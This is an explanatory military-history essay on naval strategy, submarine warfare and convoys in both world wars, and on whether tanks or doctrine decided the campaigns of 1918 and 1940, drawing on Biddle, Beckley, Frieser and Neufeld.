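| Men killed | 6,094 | 2,551 |

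Neither side lost a dreadnought battleship at Jutland. Three British battlecruisers blew up, and their crews made up more than half of the British dead. Germany lost one battlecruiser and one pre-dreadnought. Germany's losses were lighter, but its fleet had to retreat to port, and Britain had far more battleships ready for sea the next day.

The British commander, Admiral Sir John Jellicoe, could perhaps have destroyed more of the German fleet if he had pursued it harder. When German torpedo boats attacked in the evening, he turned his battleships away from the torpedoes and lost contact. He had warned the Admiralty in October 1914 that he would not chase a retreating enemy, because it might be leading him over mines or submarines. That same month a single mine had sunk HMS *Audacious*, one of Britain's newest dreadnoughts.

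Mines and torpedoes were cheap, while *Dreadnought* had cost more than £1.6 million and a replacement took about two years to build. Jellicoe also had much more to lose from a gamble than to gain. McKenna had told Parliament in 1909 that victory at sea would not necessarily end a war with Germany, but that "defeat in the home waters would certainly end the war". The German commander was also cautious, because he had fewer ships and equal losses would have weakened his fleet more. Both fleets came out again in August 1916 but did not meet. German submarines sank two British light cruisers, and a British submarine damaged a German battleship. Germany then relied mainly on submarines to attack Britain at sea.

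### The blockade

Britain's most important naval weapon against Germany was the blockade, which cut off much of Germany's overseas trade. In this "distant" blockade, British ships stayed away from the mined German coast and closed the exits from the North Sea instead. This worked because Britain lies between the North Sea and the Atlantic. Mines and patrols closed the Channel, and a squadron of cruisers, many of them converted liners, stopped merchant ships between Shetland and Norway.

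Britain used cruisers to blockade Germany, while its dreadnoughts waited at Scapa Flow in Orkney, ready to fight the German fleet if it came out to sink the cruisers. If only Germany had had dreadnoughts, it could probably have broken the blockade. So Britain badly needed dreadnoughts, but mainly because Germany had them too. If nobody had built any, Britain's older battleships, which already outnumbered Germany's, could have protected the cruisers.

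## Why did submarines fail against Britain twice?

Germany tried in both world wars to defeat Britain by sinking the merchant ships that supplied it. Its submarines, known as U-boats, sank thousands of ships, but each time the British and their allies found ways to protect their shipping or replace what they lost. American submarines did cut off Japan, another island country that depended on imports. The main difference was that Japan defended its shipping badly.

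### Holtzendorff's calculation

Under the traditional rules of war at sea, a warship had to stop a merchant ship, search it, and let the crew reach safety before sinking it. A submarine that surfaced to do this gave up its main advantage, concealment, and even one gun on a merchant ship could sink it. Unrestricted submarine warfare means sinking merchant ships without warning, including those of neutral countries, usually within a declared zone. Germany tried it in 1915 but backed down after American protests.

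In December 1916 the head of the German Admiralty Staff argued for trying again. Holtzendorff (1916), in *Chief of the Admiralty Staff Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff*, estimated that 10.75 million gross tons of shipping (a measure of the space inside a ship) supplied Britain. He expected unrestricted U-boats to sink 600,000 tons a month, or 3 million in five months, and to scare away two-fifths of the 3 million tons of neutral shipping, another 1.2 million. Britain would then lose 4.2 million tons, or 39 per cent of the total, and he thought it would have to ask for peace within the five months. If the U-boats kept to the existing restrictions, he expected them to remove only about 18 per cent, which wouldn't be enough.

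The date mattered because harvests had been poor in 1916, so Britain would have to fetch wheat from as far away as Australia, which would tie up more ships. Holtzendorff wanted to win before the next harvest. He accepted that the United States would probably enter the war, but thought it would lack the ships to bring many troops to Europe in time.

According to Herwig's *Total Rhetoric, Limited War*, bankers, grain merchants and economists helped write the memorandum, and even its opponents ended up arguing on its terms. Herwig adds that some supporters praised the U-boats as mysterious *Wunderwaffen*. The campaign began on 1 February 1917.

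### Why Britain didn't surrender

The U-boats sank roughly what Holtzendorff had promised. Losses rose from about 370,000 tons in January to 540,000 in February and 600,000 in March. April was the worst month of either world war. Herwig puts its losses at 841,000 tons, and Divernet's *List of Shipwrecks in 1917 World War 1* gives 881,000. The average for the first four months was about 630,000. But Britain had not asked for peace by August, so Holtzendorff's mistake was to assume that losing this many ships would force it to surrender.

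Holtzendorff subtracted every ton he expected to sink from the 10.75 million tons of shipping that supplied Britain. But by his own figures Britain had another 8.6 million tons in military service, and it could move ships from distant routes to the Atlantic. It could also choose what to carry, and Herwig points out that four ships a day could bring all the grain Britain needed. According to Hansard, a shipping minister said on 19 February 1918 that available British tonnage had fallen by 20 per cent in 1917, while the cargo imported in British ships had fallen by only about 2 per cent. Those figures leave out the cargo that foreign ships had stopped bringing, but they show how much slack there was in British shipping.

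Britain introduced rationing, although his experts had also thought its people too undisciplined for it. The government stretched wheat flour with other grains and had farmers plough up grassland. When Scandinavian timber for coal mines ran short, Britain put off building houses and used the timber meant for them in the mines. One might have expected a committee of economists to foresee some of this, because Germany had been making similar substitutions since 1914.

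Germany also had few submarines for the task. A 1914 staff study had estimated that a campaign around the British Isles would need at least 222. Germany had 111 when the campaign started, and because of repairs and travel, an average of only 32 were on patrol in the Atlantic and the waters around Britain in 1917.

American entry, in April 1917, did more damage to Germany than Holtzendorff expected. He was right that the army would arrive slowly, as only 225,000 soldiers had reached France by the end of the year, but by the summer of 1918 they were landing at 10,000 a day. Nearly half of the soldiers the US Navy escorted travelled in German liners that the United States had seized in its own ports. Holtzendorff had expected the liners' crews to wreck them. American credit mattered sooner than the troops. Britain had been running short of the gold and securities it needed to pay for American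 supplies, and now the US government lent it the money.

### How convoys protect ships

A convoy is a group of merchant ships that sail together, escorted by warships. Navies had used convoys for centuries, but until the spring of 1917 the Admiralty mostly sent merchant ships across the Atlantic alone. It feared that merchant captains could not keep formation and that ports would clog when many ships arrived at once. Holtzendorff's staff dismissed convoys for much the same reasons, and thought a U-boat captain would be delighted to meet one.

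Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, attributes the delay mainly to a lack of escorts. The shortage was real, but the Admiralty made it look worse by using a count of about 2,500 arrivals and departures a week, which included small coastal craft. Only about 20 ocean-going ships arrived each day.

The main benefit of a convoy comes from geometry. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a U-boat is waiting in a stretch of sea 400 miles wide and can see ships up to 10 miles away on either side. A ship crossing alone has a 20 in 400, or 5 per cent, chance of passing within sight. If 20 ships cross separately, the U-boat will see one on average. If it sinks every lone ship it sees, it will sink one on average.

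Now suppose the 20 ships cross together in a block two miles wide. The U-boat will see them if any part of the block comes within 10 miles, which has a 22 in 400 chance, or 5.5 per cent. So a convoy is barely easier to find than a single ship, and more than nine times out of ten all 20 ships get through unseen. When the U-boat does find them, it may have time to sink two before the rest have passed. It therefore sinks an average of 0.11 ships (5.5 per cent of two), about a ninth of its average against lone ships. To do as well against convoys, it would have to sink 18 of the 20 ships each time it found one.

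Convoys also helped escorts find U-boats. Destroyers on patrol had to search thousands of square miles for an enemy that could dive when it saw them coming. But a U-boat attacking a convoy had to come within torpedo range, where the escorts already were, and the track of its torpedo showed them where to drop depth charges (explosives set to go off at a chosen depth). Half a dozen escorts could guard 20 ships this way.

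Pringle (1918), in *Captain Joel R. Poinsett Pringle, Chief of Staff, Destroyer Flotillas*, passed on British figures for September to December 1917. On the main ocean routes, U-boats sank 0.7 per cent of the 3,003 British ships that sailed in convoy and 7 per cent of the 302 that sailed alone. The two groups may have differed in speed or route, so convoys may not explain the whole tenfold gap. But total losses also fell, even though nearly as many British ships were sailing in the autumn as in April. The official tables in *Convoy System* record 167 losses in 17,082 ship voyages in Atlantic convoys over the whole war, just under 1 per cent.

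According to the same tables, Britain had about 280 destroyers in home waters in April 1917. The Grand Fleet, the main battle fleet, had 99 of them, and on an average day 50 of those were in harbour, ready to go to sea with the dreadnoughts. American destroyers made a big difference at first, providing 16 of the 48 vessels that escorted Atlantic convoys in July.

The Germans adapted too, moving their U-boats closer to shore, where they could catch ships that had not yet met their escort or had just left it. The U-boats went on sinking ships until the end of the war, but not enough to defeat Britain. Germany lost 199 U-boats at sea and 5,249 men, about half of those who served in U-boats.

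### Wolf packs

Britain used convoys from the start of the Second World War, and Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, attacked them with wolf packs. The U-boats spread out in a long line across a convoy's expected route. The first to see the convoy followed it at a distance and radioed headquarters, which called in the others, and they attacked together at night on the surface. A U-boat on the surface could do about 17 knots, faster than most convoys and many escorts. It was also hard to see in the dark, and asdic, the British sonar, was designed to find submarines under water.

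This removed much of the convoy's advantage. In the example above, ten U-boats spaced 20 miles apart would cover half of the 400 miles and find the convoy about half the time. If they sank eight ships whenever they found it, the average loss would be four. The same ten U-boats would sink about ten of 20 ships sailing separately, so the convoy would still cut losses, but by 60 per cent instead of nearly 90.

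Dönitz had only 57 U-boats in September 1939 and could not regularly form large packs for some time. When the United States entered the war, he sent U-boats to its east coast, where ships were sailing alone, often silhouetted against the lights of coastal towns. The U-boats sank hundreds of ships there and in the Caribbean in the first half of 1942. The US Navy began coastal convoys in May. By late August, U-boats had sunk only five of the 2,000 ships that had sailed in these convoys, according to a newspaper report headed *Only Five Sunk from 2000 Escorted Ships*. This looks almost like a controlled test of convoys, because the submarines and the waters were the same, but Dönitz also moved many boats elsewhere once the easy targets had gone.

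Admiral Karl Dönitz moved his U-boats mostly to the middle of the Atlantic, which few aircraft could reach from Newfoundland, Iceland or Northern Ireland. Aircraft were dangerous to wolf packs even when they sank nothing, because a U-boat had to dive when its crew saw one. Under water it could manage only a few knots for any length of time, so the convoy got away. In the mid-ocean "air gap", U-boats could chase convoys on the surface all day.

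### The reversal of May 1943

The Allies brought together several countermeasures against the pack in the spring of 1943:

- Very-long-range Liberators, American bombers with extra fuel tanks, closed the air gap. A few dozen were enough, but they came late because the bombing of Germany and the Pacific war had competing claims on them.
- Escort carriers, small aircraft carriers often built on merchant hulls, sailed with some convoys and provided aircraft wherever they went.
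- Direction finding used the pack's own radio messages. Receivers on the escorts gave the bearing of a transmitting U-boat, and an escort could run down that bearing and force it to dive before the others arrived.
- Airborne radar let aircraft find surfaced U-boats at night or in cloud. The Germans had a receiver that warned of older radar, but it could not pick up the new sets, which used a much shorter wavelength thanks to a British invention, the cavity magnetron.

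There were also enough warships by then to form support groups, which could stay and hunt a U-boat for hours while the convoy's own escorts moved on. Decrypted German messages helped the Admiralty route convoys around the packs, though not always.

In mid-March 1943, about 40 U-boats attacked two convoys, HX 229 and SC 122, and sank 22 ships for the loss of one submarine. Seven weeks later, a large pack sank about a dozen ships from convoy ONS 5 but lost at least six U-boats. Germany then lost more U-boats attacking convoy SC 130, which crossed without losing a ship. Germany lost just over 40 U-boats in May, nearly three times as many as in March, and on 24 May Dönitz withdrew his U-boats from the main North Atlantic routes.

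In September 1943, Dönitz sent the U-boat packs back into the Atlantic with a torpedo that homed in on the noise of an escort's propellers. Within weeks, Allied ships were towing noisemakers to decoy it. Germany also designed the Type XXI, a submarine that was much faster underwater, but it arrived too late to matter.

The Auckland Star's *Striking Facts of Battle of Atlantic* (July 1945) gave an early British count of 460 German submarines sunk by naval and air forces, plus about 120 lost to causes not yet assessed. Later totals, which include more American successes and boats destroyed in port, come to nearly 800. Around 30,000 of the roughly 40,000 men who served in U-boats died, one of the highest death rates of any force in the war.

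### How close did Britain come to defeat?

Some British leaders thought the U-boats came very close to winning. In April 1917 Admiral Jellicoe, by then head of the navy, told the American admiral William Sims that Germany would win unless Britain could stop the losses. When Sims asked if there was a solution, Jellicoe replied, "Absolutely none that we can see now." David Lloyd George, the prime minister, and Churchill both wrote later that the U-boats had nearly succeeded.

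The shipping figures partly support them. Sir Richard F. Crawford, British Commercial Attaché at Washington, told President Wilson that the world outside the enemy countries had been losing 670,000 tons of shipping a month since February 1917, including losses from accidents. Britain was building 100,000 tons a month, and other countries apart from the United States no more than 40,000. That left a gap of 530,000 tons a month, or more than 6 million a year, which Britain could not have endured indefinitely.

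Herwig, however, thinks the campaign was "total" only in rhetoric, because Germany never had enough U-boats to carry it out. Food consumption in Britain held up, and there were no major food riots. These views are compatible, since Britain was nowhere near surrender in August 1917 but might have been in serious trouble in 1918 if it had kept sending ships out alone. Jellicoe did not yet believe in convoys, so his pessimism was reasonable.

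How serious the danger was in 1943 is also disputed. After the convoy battles in March, some Admiralty officers wondered whether convoys could keep working, and Churchill wrote after the war that the U-boat peril was the only thing that had ever really frightened him. British imports had fallen far below their pre-war level. But the American historian Clay Blair argued that Germany never came close to cutting the Atlantic route.

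The loss rates support Blair. A US Navy table, *Summary of Principal Convoys Arriving in Calendar Year 1942*, records 7,580 ship voyages in North Atlantic trade convoys that year. U-boats and other enemy forces sank 126 ships in convoy and another 39 that had fallen behind, a total of 2.2 per cent. Speed helped a great deal. On the eastbound routes, slow convoys lost 46 ships in formation and fast convoys lost nine, from similar numbers of sailings. Losses were also very uneven, which helps explain why the bad battles frightened people so much. *Convoys Arriving in January 1943* lists 14 North Atlantic trade convoys, and four slow westbound ones accounted for 14 of the 15 ships sunk in convoy.

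American shipyards made the German task harder still. In 1943 the Allies built several times as much merchant shipping as they lost. If Dönitz had held on another few months in the Atlantic, he would more likely have delayed the invasion of France than forced Britain to make peace. The greater danger to Britain would have come in 1940 and 1941, if Germany had started the war with the 300 U-boats Dönitz wanted. But Britain would have noticed such a large programme and could have built more escorts.

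The U-boats did force the Allies to spend enormous sums on escorts, aircraft and replacement ships. They also slowed shipping, because convoys had to wait to assemble and then travel at the speed of their slowest members. A weapon can be worth building for these effects even if it does not win the war, but that is harder to argue for the U-boats because three-quarters of their crewmen died.

### The American campaign against Japan

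Japan depended on imported oil, rubber, iron ore and food, and most of these imports crossed waters that American submarines could reach. The US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. But its torpedoes had the faults described earlier, and it did not fix the last of the major defects until the autumn of 1943. Japan therefore had almost two years to prepare while American torpedoes often failed.

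The Japanese navy made little use of that time. It had trained for a great battle between fleets and regarded escorting merchant ships as minor work. It did not set up a central escort command until November 1943. Even then, the convoys were usually small and had too few aircraft to cover them, and their few escorts were slow and often lacked good radar. The Americans were also reading the coded messages in which the Japanese reported their convoys' positions, so grouping ships did much less to hide them.

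| | German U-boats, 1939–45 | American submarines, 1941–45 |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant shipping sunk | about 14 million tons | about 5 million tons |
| Submarines lost | nearly 800 | 52 |
| Crew killed | about 30,000 | about 3,500 |
| Enemy merchant fleet by the end | larger than at the start | down from about 6 million tons to under 2 million |

The U-boats sank nearly three times as much shipping as American submarines, but still failed. They sank around 18,000 tons for each submarine lost, compared with more than 90,000 for the Americans. American submarines were bigger, had longer range, and carried good radar by 1944, but most of the difference came from having an easier enemy.

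Bad decisions were only part of the reason for Japan's poor response. Japan had a much smaller industry than the United States and no rich ally to replace its ships, so it would probably have lost most of its merchant fleet eventually even with better convoys. American aircraft and mines also sank a large share of those ships. But escorts were cheap compared with battleships, and Japan had put its steel into *Yamato* and *Musashi*, the two largest battleships ever built. By the spring of 1945 almost no oil was reaching Japan from Southeast Asia, and the navy had little fuel left.

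American submarines wrecked Japan's economy before bombers reached most of its cities, but the United States would very probably have won the Pacific war without the submarines.

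## Did tanks, or the way they were used, decide 1918 and 1940?

In March 1918 the German army broke the British line with almost no tanks, and in 1940 it conquered France although the Allies had more tanks. Both campaigns are evidence against a common account of twentieth-century warfare, in which machine guns gave the advantage to the defender in 1914 and tanks later gave it back to the attacker. The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) gives this account as the best example of theories that explain victory by the technology of the age. The 1940 campaign can seem to support it because armoured divisions led the German advance and France gave up after six weeks.

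The main alternative explanation is doctrine, a force's shared method of fighting, including how it combines its weapons and units. Doctrine seems to explain more than the number or quality of tanks, although the Germans could not have fought as they did in 1940 without them.

### From the Somme to Amiens

Britain built the tank to get soldiers across trenches and barbed wire under machine-gun fire. The Mark I weighed 28 tons, moved at walking pace or slower, and had armour that stopped most bullets but not shells. Its crew of eight shared one compartment with the engine and its fumes.

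The British army had 49 tanks ready for the first tank attack, on the Somme on 15 September 1916, and about 32 reached the starting line. Nine of these broke down, five got stuck, and nine couldn't keep up with the infantry. The other nine went ahead and helped take the village of Flers, but the attack didn't achieve a breakthrough. It also showed the Germans the new weapon before Britain had many tanks. The Germans responded with armour-piercing bullets, wider trenches, and field guns placed to fire directly at tanks.

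The British had 378 fighting tanks at Cambrai in November 1917, where Fuller's plan produced the advance celebrated with church bells. They lost the use of 179 on the first day, 65 to direct hits and the rest to breakdowns or ditches. The British gunners also had a new method, which was to calculate their aim from surveys and weather reports. This let about 1,000 guns open fire without the usual ranging shots, which would have warned the Germans. Ten days later the Germans counterattacked without a tank force of their own and retook most of the ground.

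The Germans did the same on a much larger scale on 21 March 1918, in Operation Michael. They attacked with more than 6,000 guns and about ten tanks, some of them captured from the British. After a five-hour bombardment, small groups of infantry with light machine guns, mortars and flamethrowers moved forward from cover to cover. They went around strongpoints and left them for the troops behind. The Germans advanced up to 65 km in about two weeks, farther than any tank attack of the war had gone.

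In *Military Power*, the political scientist Stephen Biddle (2004) treats Michael as a critical test. The Germans had few tanks and only a modest advantage in numbers, so he argues that theories based on weapons or numbers would predict that the defence would hold. He attributes the breakthrough to German tactics and to a British defence that was too shallow. The test is imperfect because thick fog hid the attackers on the first morning. The Germans failed to turn the breakthrough into a victory. Their infantry advanced on foot and outran its guns and supplies. They captured a lot of devastated land but lost about 240,000 men.

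The largest British tank attack came at Amiens on 8 August 1918, with 414 fighting tanks. The Allies advanced up to 13 km that day, and so many German soldiers surrendered that General Erich Ludendorff, who directed the German war effort, called it the black day of the German army. But the tanks did not last:

| Day at Amiens | British tanks fit for action |
|---|---|
| 8 August | 414 |
| 9 August | 145 |
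| 10 August | 85 |
| 11 August | 38 |
| 12 August | 6 |

German guns had hit many of the tanks, others had broken down, and heat and exhaust fumes had made their crews ill. Even the success of the first day depended heavily on artillery. British gunners had located about 500 of the roughly 530 German guns, using aerial photographs, muzzle flashes and the sound of firing. They shelled these guns as the attack began, which protected the tanks from the weapon most likely to destroy them.

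The Allies kept attacking successfully until November, often with few tanks. The Canadian Corps crossed the Canal du Nord in late September with 16 tanks. By then Germany had lost nearly a million men in its own offensives that year, and American soldiers were arriving in large numbers. Tanks saved many Allied lives and probably shortened the war, but the Allies would very probably have won without them.

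### Tanks in May 1940

The German military historian Karl-Heinz Frieser gives the standard count for 1940 in *The Blitzkrieg Legend* (1995). Germany had 2,439 tanks for the western campaign and the Allies had 4,204, of which 3,254 were French. The Allied total includes British tanks that arrived after the fighting began. German tanks were also no better on average. The French numbers below are approximate.

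| Tank | Number | Frontal armour | Main weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panzer I (Germany) | 523 | 13 mm | machine guns |
| Panzer II (Germany) | 955 | 15 mm, more on refitted tanks | 20 mm gun |
| Czech-built 35(t) and 38(t) (Germany) | 334 | 25 mm | 37 mm gun |
| Panzer III (Germany) | 349 | 30 mm | 37 mm gun |
| Panzer IV (Germany) | 278 | 30 mm | short 75 mm gun |
| Renault and Hotchkiss light tanks (France) | 1,700 | 40 mm | 37 mm gun |
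| Somua S35 (France) | 250–300 | over 40 mm | 47 mm gun |
| Char B1 bis (France) | 250–300 | 60 mm | 75 mm and 47 mm guns |

Three-fifths of the German tanks in 1940 were Panzer Is and IIs, which could do little against French armour. In the village of Stonne on 16 May, one French Char B1 bis destroyed 13 German tanks. Its crew later counted 140 hits on its armour, none of which had gone through.

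Armour and guns are only part of what makes a tank useful. Most French tanks had no radio, so commanders had to signal a change of direction with flags or climb out and talk to people. Nearly all German tanks could at least receive spoken orders by radio. The turret of a French tank held one man, who had to command the tank while loading, aiming and firing the gun. In a Panzer III or IV, three men in the turret shared this work. French heavy tanks also used a lot of fuel. On 15 May German armour caught part of France's 1st Armoured Division refuelling in Belgium, and the division lost most of its tanks that day.

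The armies also organised their tanks differently. Germany put all of its tanks into ten panzer divisions, each with its own motorised infantry, artillery and engineers. France had some large armoured units too, but it spread about half its tanks along the front in battalions that supported the infantry. Three of its four heavy armoured divisions were only a few months old, and the fourth was still forming. The Germans had also gained experience in Poland. Beckley (2010), in *Economic Development and Military Effectiveness*, notes that after winning there in 1939, German commanders examined their forces critically and reorganised them before attacking France.

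### Sedan

The French commander, General Maurice Gamelin, expected the main attack to come through central Belgium. He sent his best mobile forces there and his main reserve, the Seventh Army, towards the Netherlands. The wooded hills of the Ardennes seemed hard to cross quickly, so he left weaker divisions to hold the river Meuse behind them. The 55th Division at Sedan consisted mostly of older reservists.

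The Germans sent seven of their ten panzer divisions through the Ardennes. Five of these, with 1,222 tanks, belonged to a single group under General Ewald von Kleist, and three of the five, under General Heinz Guderian, attacked at Sedan. On 13 May German aircraft bombed the French positions there for most of the day. The bombing mattered a lot because it kept many French gunners in their shelters, and the French had more artillery at Sedan than the Germans.

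Infantry and engineers then crossed the Meuse in rubber boats and attacked the bunkers in small groups, much as German infantry had done in 1918. That evening, before any German tank had crossed the river, a rumour that German tanks were approaching spread among French gunners near the village of Bulson, and many of them fled.

Tanks became much more important once the Germans had a bridge. French commanders planned to seal off the crossing as they would have done in 1918, but their counterattack on 14 May started hours late, and by then German tanks were across. The French 3rd Armoured Division then arrived, but its corps commander spread it out along a defensive line instead of attacking. Guderian turned west and reached the Channel coast near Abbeville on 20 May, well over 200 km from Sedan. This cut off the best Allied armies in Belgium. Attackers on foot in 1918 could not have moved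 so fast, so the defenders would have had time to bring up reserves by rail.

German commanders could also decide faster. They told subordinates what to achieve and let them choose how, and generals like Guderian and Erwin Rommel travelled near the front with radios. Gamelin's headquarters outside Paris had no radio. By the time French orders arrived, the front line they described often no longer existed.

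### How much was luck?

Frieser argues that Germany had no ready-made plan for a "blitzkrieg", or lightning war. Its leaders had prepared for a long war, and many generals thought the Ardennes plan reckless. The army adopted it only in February 1940, after a German officer carrying papers from an earlier plan crash-landed in Belgium. In Frieser's account, the speed of the victory surprised the German high command, which several times ordered the tanks to halt.

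The German plan could have failed in several ways. Kleist's vehicles formed enormous traffic jams in the Ardennes, where they would have been easy targets, but Allied bombers mostly went elsewhere. French airmen saw the columns, but their commanders did not take the reports seriously enough. Farther north, some of Rommel's men crossed the Meuse at Houx because they found an unguarded weir. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, thinks that if the Allied generals had understood the plan sooner and sent their forces towards the Ardennes, they could have encircled the attacking army.

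He uses the campaign to argue that an AGI might have identified the best available gamble but could not have made it safe. Germany's chance of success is hard to quantify, but success was presumably much less certain than people now tend to assume. If May 1940 had been replayed ten times, a few might have ended in a stalemate in northern France.

The campaign was decisive in the strict sense for France, which signed an armistice on 22 June, but it did not decide the Second World War. Greenwood and Savage attribute the early German victories to new weapons used with new methods, and add that the Allies got better at combined arms after their first defeats. The German advantage had gone by 1943.

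### Biddle's modern system

Biddle's explanation for all of these battles is what he calls the modern system of force employment, meaning a set of techniques that armies had worked out by 1918 for surviving modern firepower. For the troops in contact with the enemy, it includes:

- cover, which stops fire, and concealment, which stops the enemy from seeing a target;
- dispersion, so that one shell cannot kill many people;
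- suppression, which means firing at defenders to keep their heads down while others move;
- small units that choose their own routes;
- combined arms, in which infantry, artillery, tanks and aircraft protect one another from the threats each handles badly.

A defending army needs depth and reserves. Positions several kilometres deep slow the attacker while reserves move up to block its path. The attacker thins out most of its front to concentrate its forces at one place.

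These techniques reduce the effect of a new weapon because its users can only kill what they can find and hit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two forces of 1,000 soldiers face guns that kill 10 per cent of exposed soldiers in an hour. One force advances in the open with everyone exposed and loses 100 men. The other moves between patches of cover, with only 50 exposed on average, and loses five. The enemy then buys guns that are four times as deadly. The first force now loses 400 men in an hour and can no longer fight, while the second loses 20 and can continue. Both forces' losses have quadrupled, so the difference between them has grown from 95 men an hour to 380.

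Biddle therefore expects better weapons to widen the gap between armies that use the modern system and armies that don't, but to change little when two skilled armies fight each other. He explains the one-sided Gulf War of 1991 this way. His theory covers conventional land war over territory. He allows that the modern system would stop working if a technology could reliably find and destroy targets whatever their cover, but he saw no such technology coming soon.

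If the theory is right, tanks should fail when an army uses them badly against a good defence. Biddle's example is Operation Goodwood in July 1944, when three British armoured divisions attacked near Caen after a huge air bombardment. The British had far more tanks and aircraft than the Germans. But their tanks advanced on a narrow front over open ground, often without enough infantry, against camouflaged guns in a deep defence with strong reserves. The British gained about 11 km and lost more than 300 tanks, many of them repairable.

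Two other explanations for Goodwood are that German guns and some German tanks were better than the British ones, and that General Bernard Montgomery may have wanted mainly to draw German armour away from the Americans farther west. Biddle considers both and finds them insufficient. But he chose Michael and Goodwood because they suited his argument, so the statistics matter.

The French defence at Sedan was poor by Biddle's standards, because it had little depth and Gamelin had sent the main reserve away. So 1940 fits his theory fairly well, even though a comparison of tanks alone would have favoured France.

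### Do numbers and technology predict victory?

Biddle tested the alternatives against data on wars since 1816 (Correlates of War), twentieth-century battles (CDB90) and ratings of weapons technology. He found that population, economic output, military spending and the size of the armed forces predicted the winner little better than a coin toss. Measures of how advanced each side's weapons were were only weakly related to the results of battles.

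A smaller count gives similar results. *The Poverty of Statistics* covers nine conflicts between great powers and finds that the side with higher military spending won six of them, while the side with the larger peacetime army won four. Nine cases can't show much, however, because guessing by coin flip would pick the winner in at least six of them about a quarter of the time.

Biddle also had trouble testing his own theory, because none of the data record whether an army used cover or kept reserves. He had to use indirect evidence, such as whether a country's armies did consistently well, and whether results became more varied as weapons grew deadlier. Most of these tests supported his theory, and most tests of rival theories went against them. But a country's armies could do consistently well for many reasons besides tactics, including the country's wealth.

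Michael Beckley, a political scientist, thinks the material theories did not get a fair test. His first objection is that countries seldom fight when one side is sure to lose, so in the wars that do happen, the weaker side tends to be more determined or to have some other advantage that makes up for its weakness. Material strength could then matter enormously and still predict the winners of recorded wars no better than a coin toss.

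His other objection is that Biddle compared the size of a country's resources with the ratio of casualties in battle, which measures how good its soldiers are. Russia's enormous army often fought badly man for man but could still win by replacing its losses. When Biddle looked at territory gained instead, the number of defending troops relative to the length of the front made a significant difference, as a theory based on numbers would predict.

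Beckley's own test used Biddle and Long's data on 381 battles since 1900. Their 2004 study, *Democracy and Military Effectiveness*, credited success in battle to education, culture and good relations between soldiers and politicians. For each battle, Beckley divided the attacker's casualties by the defender's, so a lower ratio means the attacker did better. He then added one new variable, the attacker's share of the two countries' combined income per head.

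In the 223 battles with complete data, income had a clear effect on the casualty ratio, even after he allowed for troop numbers, tanks, aircraft and artillery. The coefficient for income's effect on the logarithm of the ratio was −1.89, with a standard error of 0.58. If he used natural logarithms, as is usual, an attacker twice as rich as the defender would have a casualty ratio about half that of an attacker half as rich as the defender, though the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to almost two-thirds. Education and most of the cultural variables stopped mattering once he included income. Military spending per soldier made no significant difference either.

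The Wilson Quarterly (2010) reported that income per head was the best single predictor of which side won in the 381 battles. This overstates the result, because Beckley measured casualties, and an army can lose fewer men than its enemy and still lose the battle or the war. His full model explained only 46 per cent of the variation in casualty ratios, and removing income lowered that to 42 per cent.

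The World Wars and the Arab–Israeli wars supply a disproportionate number of the 381 battles, so the data amount to far fewer than 381 independent tests. Beckley reduced this problem by keeping only one battle per pair of countries per month, and separately by looking at whole wars between two countries, and his result held both times. But when he tried to allow for anything peculiar to each pair of countries, he had 64 variables and no significant results. When he replaced income with energy use or steel production per head, the effect of wealth disappeared once he included culture, and some of the cultural variables became significant again. The claim that wealth matters more than culture therefore depends on how he measured wealth.

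Beckley and Biddle disagree less than it seems. Beckley thinks rich countries do well partly because they can afford better training and have more capable administrators, and an army needs both to use the modern system. Income may therefore be one cause of good doctrine. But it doesn't explain much about 1940, because Germany, France and Britain had fairly similar incomes per head, and the Allies together had the larger economy.

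### Can doctrine be separated from hardware?

If the French and German armies had swapped tanks in May 1940 but kept their plans, commanders and organisation, the Germans would probably have installed radios, struggled with the one-man turrets and fuel consumption, and still had a good chance of winning. The French, with German tanks placed where their own had been, would very likely still have lost at Sedan. If neither army had had tanks or trucks, however, the Germans might have crossed the Meuse and then slowed to walking pace, as they did in 1918.

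So the way the two armies used their tanks explains most of the difference between them, and tanks made it possible for that difference to decide the campaign within weeks. A similar method had produced a breakthrough in 1918 but not a victory. Fuller saw at the time what was missing, and drew up a plan for 1919 in which thousands of tanks would break through and attack German headquarters. The plan relied on a new model that could go about 20 miles an hour, but engineers had not finished building one when the war ended.

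An army could also adopt good doctrine too late. In June 1940 the French replaced their thin line with a deeper defence of fortified villages that could hold out when the Germans went around them. The German tanks had a much harder time for the first few days. But France had already lost its best divisions in the north and had about half as many divisions left as Germany, with few reserves to counterattack.

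Radios are the hardest item to classify as part of the tank or part of the way it was used. The technology was available to France, which had a capable electrical industry. Guderian had been a signals officer in the First World War, and he insisted on radios because he wanted tank units to move quickly and change direction without waiting for written orders. French doctrine relied on careful plans and central control, so a tank without a radio seemed less of a problem.

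## Why did Germany's wonder weapons not save it?

Germany beat France in 1940 by using fairly ordinary equipment well. By 1944 it was losing to enemies who had learned similar methods and had far more of almost everything. Hitler hoped new technology would make up the difference. That year Germany sent the first rocket fighter, jet fighter, cruise missile and ballistic missile into combat. It was also building a submarine that could travel at 17 knots underwater.

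| Weapon | First used | Built | Used |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-1 flying bomb | June 1944 | about 30,000 | about 22,000 launched |
| Me 262 jet fighter | July 1944 | about 1,400 | perhaps 300 in combat |
| V-2 ballistic missile | September 1944 | about 6,000 | about 3,200 launched |
| Type XXI submarine | April 1945 | 118 | 2 on war patrols |

People often say that Germany's wonder weapons came too late. Michael Neufeld, a historian who looked after the German missiles at the Smithsonian's air and space museum, argues in *The Myth of the German “Wonder Weapons”* that they came too early, because the jet engines and many other components were not ready. Both can be true, since Germany needed the weapons before its engineers could make them work.

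### The V-1

The V-1 was a small pilotless aircraft with a simple jet engine and a warhead of about 850 kg. An autopilot held its course while a propeller on the nose measured the distance flown. After a set number of turns, the controls put the bomb into a dive. It could usually hit a target the size of London, but it was not accurate enough to hit a specific target within the city.

The first V-1s landed in England on 13 June 1944, a week after the Allies invaded Normandy, and dozens a day were soon getting through. Many families left London. According to Neufeld, Churchill was so concerned that he tried to persuade the other Allied leaders to drop poison gas on German cities.

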